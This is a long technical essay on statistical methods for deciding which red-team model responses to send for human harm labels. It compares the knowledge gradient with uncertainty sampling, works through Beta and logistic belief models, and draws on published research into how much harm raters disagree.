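A red team's pool could come close to the second case. An automated judge's scores may have low variance for most responses, which it rates as harmless, and much higher variance for the responses it scores highly. Labelling by variance would then send people to the high-scoring responses, even though the rule ignores the scores. Candidates A to D have the opposite pattern, since the standard deviation rises from 0.5 to 2 as the mean falls from 7 to 4. The example therefore shows the rules where they differ most, and is little guide to how often they differ in practice.

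### One hundred simulated problems

The closest direct comparison is a simulation in the same 2008 paper. Frazier, Powell and Dayanik randomly generated 100 selection problems with between 2 and 100 alternatives. The total number of measurements allowed was 1, 3 or 10 times the number of alternatives. They ran each policy 100,000 times on each problem and compared the average quality of the alternatives it finally selected.

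One of the policies, equal allocation, always measures the alternative with the lowest precision. Precision is one divided by the belief variance, so this policy is the same as uncertainty sampling by variance. The name fits because the policy evens out how much the evaluator knows about each alternative. When all the alternatives start with the same variance, the policy measures them in turn.

KG did better than equal allocation on all 100 problems. Luck is unlikely to explain this. If the true value of the selected alternative had a standard deviation of 1 across runs, its average over 100,000 runs would have a standard error of only about 0.003.

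Three other policies came close to KG: interval estimation, optimal computing budget allocation (OCBA) and LL(S), which tries to reduce the expected opportunity cost. All three take into account both how good an alternative looks and how uncertain it is. Most of KG's advantage over uncertainty sampling therefore seems to come from using the means at all, and little from its particular formula.

For the four candidates, interval estimation picks A if its multiple of the standard deviation is below 1. If the multiple is between 1 and 4, it picks D, as KG does. Above 4, the multiple gives the standard deviation so much weight that interval estimation picks C, as uncertainty sampling does. Powell reports a test with correlated beliefs in which interval estimation beat KG, but only after careful tuning of the multiple.

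The simulation had no boundary between good and bad alternatives, so its results apply only to the variance form of uncertainty sampling. The boundary form could do better or worse, depending on where the team puts the boundary.

### How much the assumptions helped KG

Every run drew the true values from the same prior distribution that KG started with, so KG always had an accurate estimate of how far off its beliefs might be. An accurate prior matters more for KG than for uncertainty sampling by variance, which ignores the prior means when choosing what to measure.

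Suppose the automated judge underrated C's harm, which is really 9. That is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean of the evaluator's belief about C, which gives a value at least this high a probability of 0.6%. Uncertainty sampling labels C first. A rating of 9 raises C's mean to 8, and the evaluator selects it. KG labels D first. If D's rating is 6, as expected, KG labels B second, and if B's rating is also as expected, it labels C third. A team with two labels would find C with uncertainty sampling but miss it with KG.

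In the simulation, such surprises occurred exactly as often as the prior implied, so they raised uncertainty sampling's average only a little. They may be more common in a real pool. Suppose there is some chance that C is a type of response the judge misreads, in which case its true harm is 9, compared with 7 for A. Otherwise, the evaluator's belief about C is correct. A first label on C then gains 1.79 points on average if the judge has misread it and 0.035 points if it hasn't, while a label on D gains 0.150 points. Labeling C is therefore better if the judge misreads more than about 7% of responses like C. A careful evaluator who knew this would include it in the starting belief, and KG would then choose C too, but the team may not know it.

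The noise was also normal, and the policies were given its variance. Overestimating the noise might not have changed KG's choices. In the example, raising the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 4 reduces the value of a label on D from 0.150 to 0.006, but D remains the best choice. Coarse rating scales depart from the model in a different way, because a rater with only two or three options cannot give the very high score that a candidate far below the leader would need to overtake it.

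The simulation also assumed independent beliefs, so each measurement gave information about only one alternative. Many responses in a red team's pool resemble each other, and either rule could use this similarity, but the simulation can't show which would gain more from it.

The simulations probably made uncertainty sampling look better than it would for the red team, because even the smallest budgets allowed one measurement per alternative, while 200 labels for 10,000 responses come to 0.02 per response. Suppose the automated judge supplies a belief mean for each response and the evaluator gives them all the same standard deviation. Uncertainty sampling then ranks all the responses equally. Labelling a response makes it less uncertain than the unlabelled ones, so the 200 labels go to 200 different responses, chosen without using the judge's scores. The chance of labelling the most harmful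 response is 2%, the same as with random selection. KG starts at the top of the judge's ranking, so it should find a very harmful response much sooner if the judge is even moderately good.

### A conflicting result about KG

Other simulations have been less favourable to KG, although they compared it with different methods. Chick, Branke and Schmidt (2007) tested new procedures that, like KG, choose each sample to maximise the expected value of the information it provides. The older procedures planned samples in batches and relied on approximations that become accurate as samples accumulate. The new procedures did better in some scenarios with few systems and a small, fixed number of samples, but the older ones did better with a medium or large number of systems, a high required probability of correct selection, or a stopping rule that responded to the data.

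In *Sequential sampling to myopically maximize the expected value of information* (2010), the same three researchers found more generally that once a procedure allocates more than a few dozen samples, the harm from looking only one sample ahead usually outweighs the benefit of calculating that sample's value more exactly. In the 2008 simulation, however, KG had been competitive with the same family of older procedures, which includes LL(S), with up to 1,000 measurements.

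Frazier, Powell and Dayanik attributed the conflict to the stopping rules. Their own simulation took a fixed number of samples, whereas a procedure with an adaptive rule stops when the data seem good enough. A poor stopping rule can end sampling too soon, which makes a good way of allocating samples look bad.

Chick and Frazier, who came from opposite sides of this disagreement, later found evidence that stopping rules can have such an effect. In their simulated choice among twenty systems, the multi-step version of KG took 133 samples on average and had an opportunity cost of 1,642. They then changed only its stopping rule, so that it also considered plans that spread samples over several systems. The average rose to 181 samples, and the opportunity cost fell to 873.

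They also combined the new stopping rule with a sequential version of the LL procedure. The opportunity cost fell further, to 562, but the average run took 449 samples. LL was much better on opportunity cost alone, but after subtracting the cost of sampling, the two procedures were practically equal, with net rewards of 185,694 and 185,736.

Stopping rules may still not explain the whole conflict. In 2007 Chick, Branke and Schmidt listed the number of systems as a separate condition, and the few dozen samples in their 2010 paper are a budget limit. The procedures also differed in whether the noise variances were known. According to Chick and Frazier, the three researchers' one-step rule works on the same principle as KG but is for unknown variances, which it has to estimate from its samples.

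A red team with 200 prepaid labels has a fixed budget, which favours KG. But it also has a very large pool and more than a few dozen labels, which both count against KG because it accounts only for the effect of the next label. These drawbacks are a reason to consider procedures closely related to KG. They don't support uncertainty sampling, because the procedures that beat KG also concentrate their samples where the results are likely to affect the final selection.

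### Later experiments

*Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (Wang and Powell, 2016) reports further simulations of KG against other selection policies. KG was competitive or significantly better, especially in the early iterations, which is encouraging for a team that will run out of labels early. However, the paper also concludes that no policy is best for every class of problem, and that a theoretical guarantee is not a reliable way to predict which policy will do best on a particular one.

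Their simulations still used numerical measurements with normal noise. Wang, Wang and Powell (2015), in *The Knowledge Gradient with Logistic Belief Models for Binary Classification*, moved closer to a red team's task. Each label is a yes or a no, and the goal is to find the alternative with the highest probability of a yes. They estimate these probabilities from the alternatives' features by logistic regression, and calculate the expected value of each label as in ordinary KG. They found the method effective on standard machine-learning datasets, whose labels are already known. Such tests replace simulated measurements with real data but leave out disagreement between human raters.

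## What goes wrong when a label says only "harmful" or "safe"?

Some red teams ask raters to label each response harmful or safe instead of scoring it. This is quicker, and nobody has to explain what separates a 6 from a 7, but it changes how the knowledge gradient (KG) is calculated. Under the normal model, a sufficiently extreme score could always put a trailing candidate in the lead, so labeling an uncertain candidate always had some value. With only two labels, a rater can say nothing stronger than "harmful", and one such label is often not enough to change the selection. The KG value can then be exactly zero for every candidate in the pool.

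If a "harmful" label counts as 1 and a "safe" label as 0, a response's true harm is the share of qualified raters who would call it harmful. The worst response is the one that the largest share of raters would flag. A crude insult and a working recipe for a poison both have a true harm of 1 if every rater would flag them.

### Beliefs that count verdicts

True harm now lies between 0 and 1, and a normal distribution fits badly near either end. The usual replacement is the Beta distribution. It has two parameters, a and b, and its density at a true harm of θ is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1). Its mean and variance are

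mean = a / (a + b)

variance = ab / ((a + b)² (a + b + 1))

The evaluator updates the belief by adding 1 to a for each harmful verdict and 1 to b for each safe one. The starting values work like verdicts that the evaluator has already seen. Beta(1,1) is flat, so every true harm from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Beta(1,19) has a mean of 0.05 and suits a pool in which harm is rare. The belief's mean is the probability that the next verdict will be "harmful".

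A verdict moves the mean less when the counts are larger. One harmful verdict raises the mean of Beta(1,1) from 0.5 to 0.67, but it raises the mean of Beta(10,10) only from 0.5 to 0.52.

Under the normal model, a label reduced the standard deviation by the same amount whatever the rating was. With Beta beliefs, the change depends on the verdict, and a surprising verdict can leave the evaluator less sure than before. For a Beta(1,19) candidate, which the evaluator expects to be harmless, a safe verdict reduces the standard deviation from 0.048 to 0.045, while a harmful verdict increases it to 0.063.

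### When no single label can change the selection

As before, let m be the highest mean among the other candidates. Only a harmful verdict can put a trailing candidate in front, so for such a candidate

KG value = a/(a + b) × max(0, (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) − m)

The leader can lose its place only after a safe verdict, so for the leader

KG value = b/(a + b) × max(0, m − a/(a + b + 1))

Suppose the leader is at Beta(8,2), with a mean of 0.8, and the only challenger is at Beta(1,1), with a mean of 0.5. A harmful verdict on the challenger would raise its mean to 0.67, still below the leader's. A safe verdict on the leader would lower its mean to 0.73, still above the challenger's. The knowledge gradient therefore gives both labels a value of zero, although there is a 20% chance that the challenger is the more harmful of the two.

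The normal formula would give a different answer here. With the same means and variances, s is 1/6 and z is −1.8, so a label on the challenger has a value of 0.0024. The formula's s is correct, because the challenger's mean will move up or down by exactly 1/6. But the normal model also allows larger moves, including the move of more than 0.3 that the challenger would need to take the lead.

The problem is worse when harm is rare. Suppose all 10,000 responses start at Beta(1,19). A first label on any of them is worth 0.0023, because a harmful verdict would raise that response's mean to 2/21, or about 0.095, while the others stay at 0.05. The evaluator works through unlabelled responses until a rater flags one, which takes 20 labels on average.

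With one response at 0.095, every label in the pool is worth zero:

- A harmful verdict on an unlabelled response would only draw it level with the leader.
- A response with one safe verdict would reach only 2/22, or 0.091.
- The leader would rise to 0.136 after another harmful verdict or fall to 0.091 after a safe one. It would stay in front either way, and its expected mean is still 0.095.

About 180 labels remain, and the responses all have the same KG score, so the choice depends on how the software breaks ties. If it takes the first response in the file, and no rater would flag that response, all the remaining labels go to it. If it breaks ties at random, nearly every label goes to a response that nobody has read, which amounts to a random search.

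The random search lasts until a rater flags a second response. The two flagged responses then tie at 0.095, and a label on either has a KG value of 0.0039. If the next verdict on one of them is "safe", KG selects that response for labeling again, because another harmful verdict would still put it ahead and no other label can change which response is ultimately selected. The response has a 44% chance of receiving ten safe verdicts in a row before its KG value falls to zero.

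Uncertainty sampling by variance does better here than its results in the normal simulations would suggest. The flagged response has the largest standard deviation in the pool, so it gets the next label. It keeps getting labels until eight safe verdicts in a row make it less uncertain than the unlabelled responses. This is a sensible way to check a suspicious response, and it works because responses with higher means tend to have higher variances when the means are below one half.

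For a fixed number of labels, the standard deviation falls as the mean rises above one half. Beta(19,1) has the same standard deviation as Beta(1,19), so a response that almost every rater would flag gets no higher priority than one that almost no rater would flag. An evaluator who chooses responses by variance will therefore tend to collect labels on those that divide the raters.

### Buying several labels at once

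One label on the Beta(1,1) challenger is worth nothing, but several together may be worth something. Two harmful verdicts would raise its mean to 0.75, three would tie it with the leader at 0.8, and four would raise it to 5/6, about 0.033 above the leader. Under a flat belief, every number of harmful verdicts from zero to four is equally likely, so the chance of getting four is one in five. The block of four labels is therefore worth 0.2 × 0.033, or about 0.007.

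| Labels on the challenger | Value of the block | Average value per label |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.0067 | 0.0017 |
| 5 | 0.0095 | 0.0019 |
| 6 | 0.0107 | 0.0018 |
| 8 | 0.0111 | 0.0014 |
| 10 | 0.0136 | 0.0014 |

This is the S-curve seen earlier with noisy scores, but more extreme, because the first three labels are worth exactly nothing. Powell and Ryzhov compare such a label to judging a new player by whether the team won. Their claim that the S-curve always arises when an experiment has only two outcomes is slightly too strong. If two candidates both start at Beta(1,1), the first label on one of them is worth 0.083, and a second label on the same candidate adds nothing.

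Economists noticed the general pattern much earlier. In 1984, Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that under certain conditions information has increasing marginal returns over some range, so a buyer in that range should get either a substantial amount of information or none. Chade and Schlee (2001) revisit this result in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*.

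*Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* (Frazier and Powell, 2010) shows that, when choosing the best of several alternatives, the returns from measuring diminish once each alternative has enough measurements. Before that point, when there are many identical alternatives, it is often better to ignore some of them than to spread the measurements evenly.

The same is true of the pool where every response starts at Beta(1,19). Suppose the team must divide its 200 labels evenly among some of the responses before it sees any verdicts.

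| Labels per response | Responses labelled | Expected true harm of the selected response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.108 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.117 |
| 8 | 25 | 0.120 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.114 |

Labeling 25 responses eight times each is better than labeling 200 once each, even though it leaves 9,975 responses unlabeled. When each response gets only one label, several will usually be labeled harmful, and the evaluator cannot tell which of these is the worst.

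The right number of responses to label depends on how noisy the labels are. Powell and Ryzhov reproduce a calculation by Frazier and Powell in which an experimenter divides 50 measurements among up to 50 alternatives. At a low noise level, it was best to measure each of the 50 once. With the noise parameter 32 times as high, it was best to pick eight alternatives arbitrarily and leave the rest unmeasured.

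None of the red team's plans finds a response nearly as harmful as the worst one. If true harm followed a Beta(1,19) distribution, the worst of 10,000 responses would have a true harm of about 0.40 on average, more than three times what the best plan in the table finds. The team would probably gain more from a good automated judge than from a better way of dividing the labels.

Frazier and Powell's remedy for KG is a rule called KG(*). For each candidate, the evaluator calculates the average value per label of a block of n labels, for every possible n. The candidate's score is the highest of these averages, and the candidate with the highest score gets the next label. For the Beta(1,1) challenger, the best block is five labels, with an average of 0.0019. The leader's best average is far lower, because it would take at least seven safe verdicts to bring the leader's estimate below 0.5.

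The strategy is fully sequential, so the evaluator can collect one label and recalculate instead of collecting the whole block. If the first verdict on the challenger is "safe", the challenger would then need eight "harmful" verdicts in a row to overtake the leader, and in a larger pool another candidate would probably be a better choice. Uncertainty sampling by variance also starts with the challenger, but it would not switch to the leader until the challenger had received six "safe" verdicts in a row.

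In the rare-harm pool, KG(*) breaks the tie after the first harmful verdict. Labelling an unlabelled response scores about 0.00023, based on a block of six or seven labels. This is a tenth of the first label's score, but it is higher than the score for the leader or for any response that already has a safe verdict. The evaluator therefore moves on to new responses because they score highest, rather than through a random tie-break.

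According to *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient*, a summary of research by Powell's group, KG(*) gives good results when there is a significant S-curve effect. But Powell and Ryzhov point out that it implicitly assumes a budget large enough to complete the block, which is a problem when labels are scarce. An evaluator with three labels left should not start on a candidate that needs five. Their alternative replaces the best block size with a single number for all candidates, tuned in simulations with the same budget as the real problem. This gives up one of KG's attractions, which is that it has nothing to tune.

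### A rule that labels one item forever

Zero-value labels also cause trouble when the goal is to sort items into two classes instead of finding the worst one. Chen, Lin and Zhou (2014), in *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling*, studied a requester who pays crowd workers to label items as positive or negative. An item is positive if at least half of all reliable workers would call it positive. The requester can buy a fixed number of labels and wants to classify as many items as possible correctly.

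Their example has three items, five labels already collected and money for one more. All three items started at Beta(1,1).

| Item | Labels so far | Belief | Chance of classifying it correctly now | Change after a positive label | Change after a negative label | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | two positive | Beta(3,1) | 7/8 | +1/16 | −3/16 | 0 |
| 2 | one positive, one negative | Beta(2,2) | 1/2 | +3/16 | +3/16 | 3/16 |
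| 3 | one positive | Beta(2,1) | 3/4 | +1/8 | −1/4 | 0 |

The last label should go to item 2. For item 3, a positive label is twice as likely as a negative one but changes the chance by half as much, so the two possible changes average out to zero. The same is true for item 1, where a positive label is three times as likely but changes the chance by a third as much.

Chen and colleagues proved that this cancellation is general. When the starting values are whole numbers, one more label has a positive expected gain only if a and b are equal. If they differ, one label can't improve the classification, because it can at most make them equal, and moving the item to the other class takes a further label.

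KG can end up labeling the same item forever. Suppose the software breaks ties by taking the first item in the list. KG first labels each item with equal counts once. No item then has equal counts, so every value is zero and KG labels the first item in the list. It keeps choosing that item because either every value is still zero, or the item's counts have become equal again and it is the only one with a positive value. All the other items keep the class they had after the first round, however large the budget is.

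Frazier, Powell and Dayanik proved that KG always returns to a neglected candidate when beliefs are normally distributed. Their proof requires the value of labeling that candidate to stay above zero, which it doesn't here.

Breaking ties at random prevents the endless repetition, since every item will eventually get more labels. But after the first round, at most one item at a time has equal counts, so most choices are random. In simulations with 50 items, Chen and colleagues found this version only slightly more accurate than choosing every item at random.

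### Choosing by the better of two verdicts

Chen and colleagues' solution is the optimistic knowledge gradient. The requester scores each item by whichever of the two possible labels would improve the classification more, instead of averaging over both. In the example, items 1, 2 and 3 score 1/16, 3/16 and 1/8. Item 2 still ranks first, but items 1 and 3 no longer tie at zero. Item 3, which has fewer labels, ranks above item 1.

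This rule is provably consistent, meaning that it classifies every item correctly if the budget grows without limit and no item is exactly at one half. The optimistic score is positive for every pair of counts and shrinks toward zero as labels accumulate, so the requester always returns to a neglected item, as happens under KG with normal beliefs. A pessimistic version, which scores each item by the worse of the two labels, fails in the same way as ordinary KG.

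Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy on a small budget, so Chen and colleagues tested the rule in simulations with 50 items and between 2 and 20 labels per item. It was the most accurate method in most settings. One competitor matched it when most items were easy to classify, and another, based on the Gittins index, matched it when most were ambiguous.

Chen and colleagues also used real labels from a language task in which ten workers judged, for each of 800 sentence pairs, whether one sentence followed from the other. When the optimistic rule also estimated how reliable each worker was, it reached 92.05% accuracy with 40% of the labels, an average of four per pair. Its accuracy then declined slightly, which they attribute to the rule being able to choose only among labels that workers had already given. In the version that treated all workers alike, the Gittins method was slightly more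 accurate than the optimistic rule but took 131 seconds to run for 8,000 labels, compared with 5.5 seconds for the optimistic rule.

In one simulation where most items belonged to the same class, the optimistic rule with a flat Beta(1,1) starting belief needed at least 16 labels per item to match the version that started from the true distribution. A red team faces the same imbalance when few responses are harmful, and with 200 labels for 10,000 responses, it has too few to correct a bad starting belief.

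These results are about classifying every item, and the optimistic rule does not carry over well to finding the worst one. Suppose the leader is at Beta(8,2) and the challenger at Beta(1,1). A "harmful" label on the leader would raise the highest mean from 0.8 to 0.82, while the same label on the challenger would leave it unchanged, because the challenger's mean would rise only to 0.67. The optimistic rule would therefore keep labeling the leader as long as the leader's mean stayed above 0.67. If the leader's true harm is 0.8, the challenger might never get a label. The consistency proof fails here because it requires every neglected item to have a positive score, and the challenger's score is zero.

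### Verdicts that count for similar responses

In all these examples, a verdict on one response changes only the belief about that response. If the evaluator predicts harm from features that many responses share, a single verdict can change the predictions for the whole pool, so it is more likely to change the selection.

Wang, Wang and Powell (2017), in *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decision Making for Expensive Cost Functions*, extended their 2015 version of KG for logistic regression to other models of this kind. Each alternative has a list of features x, and the probability of a positive outcome, here a harmful verdict, is

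P(harmful) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. In logistic regression it is 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and in probit regression it is Φ(t), the same function as in the normal KG formula. The evaluator doesn't know the weights w but has a normal belief about each of them. After each verdict the exact belief is no longer normal, so Wang, Wang and Powell replace it with a normal approximation, which they then update with the next verdict.

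To value a label on one response, the evaluator updates the weights twice, once as if the verdict were "harmful" and once as if it were "safe". Each time, they recalculate the predictions for the whole pool and note the highest. Then

KG value = p × M₊ + (1 − p) × M₋ − M

where p is the current predicted probability of a harmful verdict, M is the highest prediction now, and M₊ and M₋ are the highest predictions after a harmful and a safe verdict. For 10,000 responses this means 200 million predictions before each label. That is far more work than with independent beliefs, though it may still cost less than an expert's time.

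Suppose a probit model predicts harm from one feature, x, which measures how technical a response is, from −2 for very general to 2 for very technical. The evaluator does not know whether technical responses are more or less harmful, so the weight on x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and every response has a predicted harm of 0.5.

A verdict of "harmful" on a response with x = 2 raises the prediction for all responses like it to 0.80. A verdict of "safe" lowers that prediction but raises the prediction for responses with x = −2 to 0.80, because it suggests that general responses are the harmful ones. Either verdict raises the highest prediction by 0.30. With independent Beta beliefs, a verdict of "safe" never raised the highest mean.

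A label on a response with x = 1 is worth less, at 0.22, and one with x = 0 is worth nothing, because the model predicts 0.5 for it whatever the weight is. In Wang, Wang and Powell's experiments, KG also mostly chose alternatives near the edge of the feature range.

A label can be worth nothing even when responses share features. Suppose the evaluator is already fairly sure that technical responses are more harmful, and the weight on technicality has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Even a "safe" verdict on a response with x = 2 would only reduce the mean to about 0.9. The most technical responses would still have the highest expected harm after any verdict, so every label is again worth zero. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' proof that the value is never negative. The problem should be less common with several features, because a verdict also changes their relative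 weights.

They also proved that KG finds the best alternative as the number of labels grows without limit, provided that the logistic model is correct.

In one simulated run with 200 alternatives and two features, the knowledge gradient (KG) identified the best alternative after three labels. In another, with 300 alternatives and three features, it needed ten labels. These runs illustrate how shared features can reduce the number of labels needed, but they are single examples. After a few labels, the model's predictions were accurate near the best alternative and moderately wrong elsewhere. That is acceptable for someone who only needs to find the most harmful response, which counts as the "best" alternative in this search.

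The main comparison gave each method 30 labels and averaged the opportunity cost over 100 runs. It tested the knowledge gradient against methods including random selection, uncertainty sampling, expected improvement, Thompson sampling and an upper-confidence-bound method. The knowledge gradient had the lowest opportunity cost in most cases, especially in the early rounds. Uncertainty sampling did quite well on some datasets and badly on others.

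Wang and colleagues reported similar results in 2015, in a comparison with other methods for training classifiers. Uncertainty sampling was again erratic, while random selection was fairly dependable. They suggest that rules for training classifiers choose labels that improve predictions across all alternatives, which helps to find the best one only once the whole model is good. A team that stops after a few dozen labels may never have a model that good.

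This is the most relevant evidence so far for choosing between the two rules, because it combines yes-or-no labels, a small budget and the goal of finding the maximum. But the experiments favoured KG's model. Although the features came from real datasets on subjects such as breast cancer and blood donation, the researchers replaced the original labels with ones simulated from a logistic model of the same form that KG used for its predictions. A red team can't be sure that the features it can measure account for what raters call harmful.

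## What does a human harm rating measure, and how noisy is it?

Harm ratings depend on what the red team asks raters to judge. It may ask whether the model did what the prompt requested, how much damage the response could do, or whether anyone could actually use it. Suppose the model complies with two requests, producing fifty fake product reviews that are ready to post and steps for building a bomb that would not work. A rater who scores severity will probably rank the bomb response higher, while one who scores usability will rank the reviews higher.

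Many red-teaming papers do not include their own definition of harm. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 of them in *What Counts as Attack Success?* and found that five had their own definition and 23 had none. Most of the others used a definition from earlier work or left an automated judge to decide what counted as harmful.

To test how much the choice of criterion matters, the researchers put 520 harmful requests to two Llama models, using two attack methods, and ran eight automated judges from the reviewed papers on the 2,080 responses. One researcher also labelled the 1,040 responses to the weaker attack by hand, under a written criterion, and counted 48 as harmful. The judges' success rates for that attack ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. All eight judges counted 918 of the responses as failed attacks and 10 as successful. They disagreed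 on the remaining 112, which include 39 of the 48 that the researcher labelled harmful. The choice of criterion therefore matters most for the responses that a search for the most harmful one would find.

The written criterion covered both whether the response complied with the request and what consequences it could have. For requests about weapons or hacking, an attack succeeded if the response gave steps toward the goal, even if they would not work. For fake news, the content had to be capable of causing harm, so an obvious joke did not count as a success. When a model agreed to explain bomb-making but then gave a sauce recipe, the annotator labelled the attack a failure because the response did not carry out the request.

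A usability rating partly measures what the rater knows. Wan and colleagues note that a programmer can tell whether code would run but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country.

Raters can also give their own view of harm or estimate other people's. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) asked for both when raters judged AI-generated images, and found that raters' demographics influenced their own views. Definitions of harm also affect which outputs enter the pool. In 22,500 simulated attacks, Feffer and colleagues found lower success rates when the attacker's instructions defined harm explicitly.

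### How much do raters disagree?

Most annotation projects collect three to five ratings per item, too few to show how raters' opinions vary. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which users tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They dropped 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 ratings per conversation. A rating counted as unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any of the questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics or policy violations. Just over 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

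Each conversation also had a label from a trust and safety expert, which differed from the crowd's majority vote 34% of the time. In 30% of the conversations the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4% the reverse happened. A red team that hires crowd workers may therefore search for a different response from one that hires specialists.

Specialists also disagree with each other. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 model responses to mental-health prompts on five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. For severity of potential harm, the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in single ratings that comes from real differences between the responses, was 0.186. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised it to 0.406, still below the 0.60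 needed to count as good.

How much raters agree depends on the question they are asked. *Rating the Raters* (2026) measures agreement by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. People rating comments in that study reached 0.81 on a question about respect but 0.54 on one about status. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) found an average reliability of 0.07 when people rated imagined scenarios of AI's effects for severity, magnitude and plausibility.

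A search for the most harmful response can ignore disagreement about nearly harmless responses, but not about severe ones. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports generally strong agreement on harm. Raters mostly differed over whether a response was "not at all" or "mildly" harmful, and almost never gave scores at opposite ends of the scale. But the psychiatrists disagreed most about high-severity cases, and more about responses that might support suicidal thoughts than about those concerning ADHD, so a red team can't assume that its raters will agree about the most harmful responses.

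### Estimating the noise

The knowledge gradient (KG) needs the noise variance λ, and an ICC gives a first estimate. If the evaluator's starting belief about each response has the same variance σ² as true harm has across the pool, then

λ/σ² = (1 − ICC) / ICC

For the psychiatrists' severity ratings, this ratio is 0.814/0.186, or about 4.4. The starting belief therefore carries more weight than four ratings, and a single rating changes it only slightly. Raising the reliability of the average rating to 0.75 would take 14 ratings per response.

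A single noise figure for the whole pool hides differences between candidates. In the earlier example, the noise had a standard deviation of 1 for all four candidates, and KG chose D because a label on it was worth 0.150 points. If raters disagree twice as much about D, the value of that label falls to 0.060, and KG chooses B instead, at 0.100. B is the right choice if the goal is to gain the most from one label. But if raters disagree most about suicide and self-harm, as the psychiatrists did, KG will direct labels away from responses that a red team has strong reasons to check.

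The evaluator usually has to estimate a candidate's noise from the same few ratings that determine its mean. For this case, the one-step rule in *Sequential sampling to myopically maximize the expected value of information* replaces KG's normal curve with Student's t distribution, whose heavier tails allow for the possibility that the estimate of the noise is too low. Suppose a candidate has n ratings with sample variance v, and the evaluator knew nothing about it beforehand. With d = n − 1,

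s = √(v / (n(n + 1)))

value = s × [ ((d + z²)/(d − 1)) × t(z) + z × T(z) ]

Here z is again minus the gap to the strongest rival divided by s, and t and T are the density and cumulative probability of the t distribution with d degrees of freedom. As ratings accumulate, the formula approaches the ordinary KG formula.

With few ratings, the two values can differ greatly. Suppose four raters score a response 5, 5, 6 and 8, and its strongest rival has a mean of 7. The response has a mean of 6 and a sample variance of 2, so s is 0.32. Treating that variance as known gives the next label a value of 0.00007. The t version gives 0.015, over two hundred times as much, because four ratings are weak evidence that the noise is that small.

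The formula needs at least three ratings per candidate, which would take 30,000 labels for the whole pool. It also fails when all the raters agree by chance. Four scores of 6 give a sample variance of zero, so s is zero and the candidate never gets another label. Such agreement can easily happen on a five-point scale. A red team would do better to collect several ratings on a small pilot sample, estimate the noise for each type of response, and use those estimates across the pool.

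### A second rating or a new response?

Suppose every response starts with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the raters are as inconsistent as the psychiatrists, so λ is 4.4. The first response gets a 6, which raises its mean only to 3.56. A second rating of that response is worth 0.009 points and a first rating of a new one is worth 0.020, so KG selects a new response next.

If the next response gets a 5, its mean becomes 3.37, close behind the leader. A second rating on either response is then worth 0.068, more than three times as much as a rating on an unrated response.

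KG considers only one label at a time, so comparing whole plans also helps. The table shows the expected true harm of the selected response if the team divides 200 labels evenly. The last column is for more consistent raters, with an ICC of 0.8.

| Ratings per response | Responses rated | ICC of 0.186 | ICC of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 4.18 | 5.46 |
| 2 | 100 | 4.40 | 5.36 |
| 4 | 50 | 4.55 | 5.18 |
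| 8 | 25 | 4.58 | 4.94 |
| 20 | 10 | 4.39 | 4.53 |

If raters are consistent, each rating should go to a new response. If they are as inconsistent as the psychiatrists, the team gets better results by giving 25 responses eight ratings each, though the gain over four ratings each is tiny. Rater agreement matters more than how the ratings are divided, since consistent raters who rate each response once find a response almost a full point more harmful than inconsistent raters find with their best plan.

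Published advice on whether to rate more items or collect more ratings per item is mostly about comparing whole systems. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating twice as many documents once each ranked systems more stably than rating each document twice. In the simulations of *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), the better choice depended on the metric. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that, for one metric, the best number of raters per DICES conversation rose from 40 to 100 once the analysis accounted for how individual raters behave across conversations. Errors on single items partly cancel when a comparison of systems averages over many items, but not when a search has to pick the one worst response.

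### What is a point of harm worth?

KG adds and subtracts harm scores, so it assumes that a point means the same amount of harm everywhere on the scale. Suppose the current leader has a known true harm of 7, and the evaluator can get one noiseless label for either response X or response Y. X has a true harm of 8 or 4, with equal probability. Y has a true harm of 10 with probability 10%, and otherwise 2.

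A label on X is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 points and a label on Y is worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so KG selects X for labeling. Suppose the team then decides that its scale understates the worst harms and counts every point above 8 as three, so that a 10 becomes a 14. A label on X is still worth 0.5, but a label on Y is now worth 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, so KG selects Y instead.

Stretching the scale keeps every possible harm in the same order, and the leader still has the highest belief mean, followed by X and then Y. Neither scale is wrong, but the stretched one is probably closer to what the team cares about if an 8 is a nasty insult campaign and a 10 is a usable recipe for a nerve agent.

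Uncertainty sampling by closeness to a boundary does not have this problem, provided the boundary moves with the scale. X has a 50% chance of exceeding a boundary of 5, and Y has a 10% chance, however much the team stretches the top scores. Uncertainty sampling by variance depends on the scale, because stretching the top scores gives more weight to uncertainty about them.

When raters disagree, stretching the scale can change which response is rated worst. Suppose every rater gives one response a 7, while half give another a 4 and half give it a 9. The averages are 7 and 6.5. If the stretched scale turns the 9s into 11s, the second response has the higher average, 7.5.

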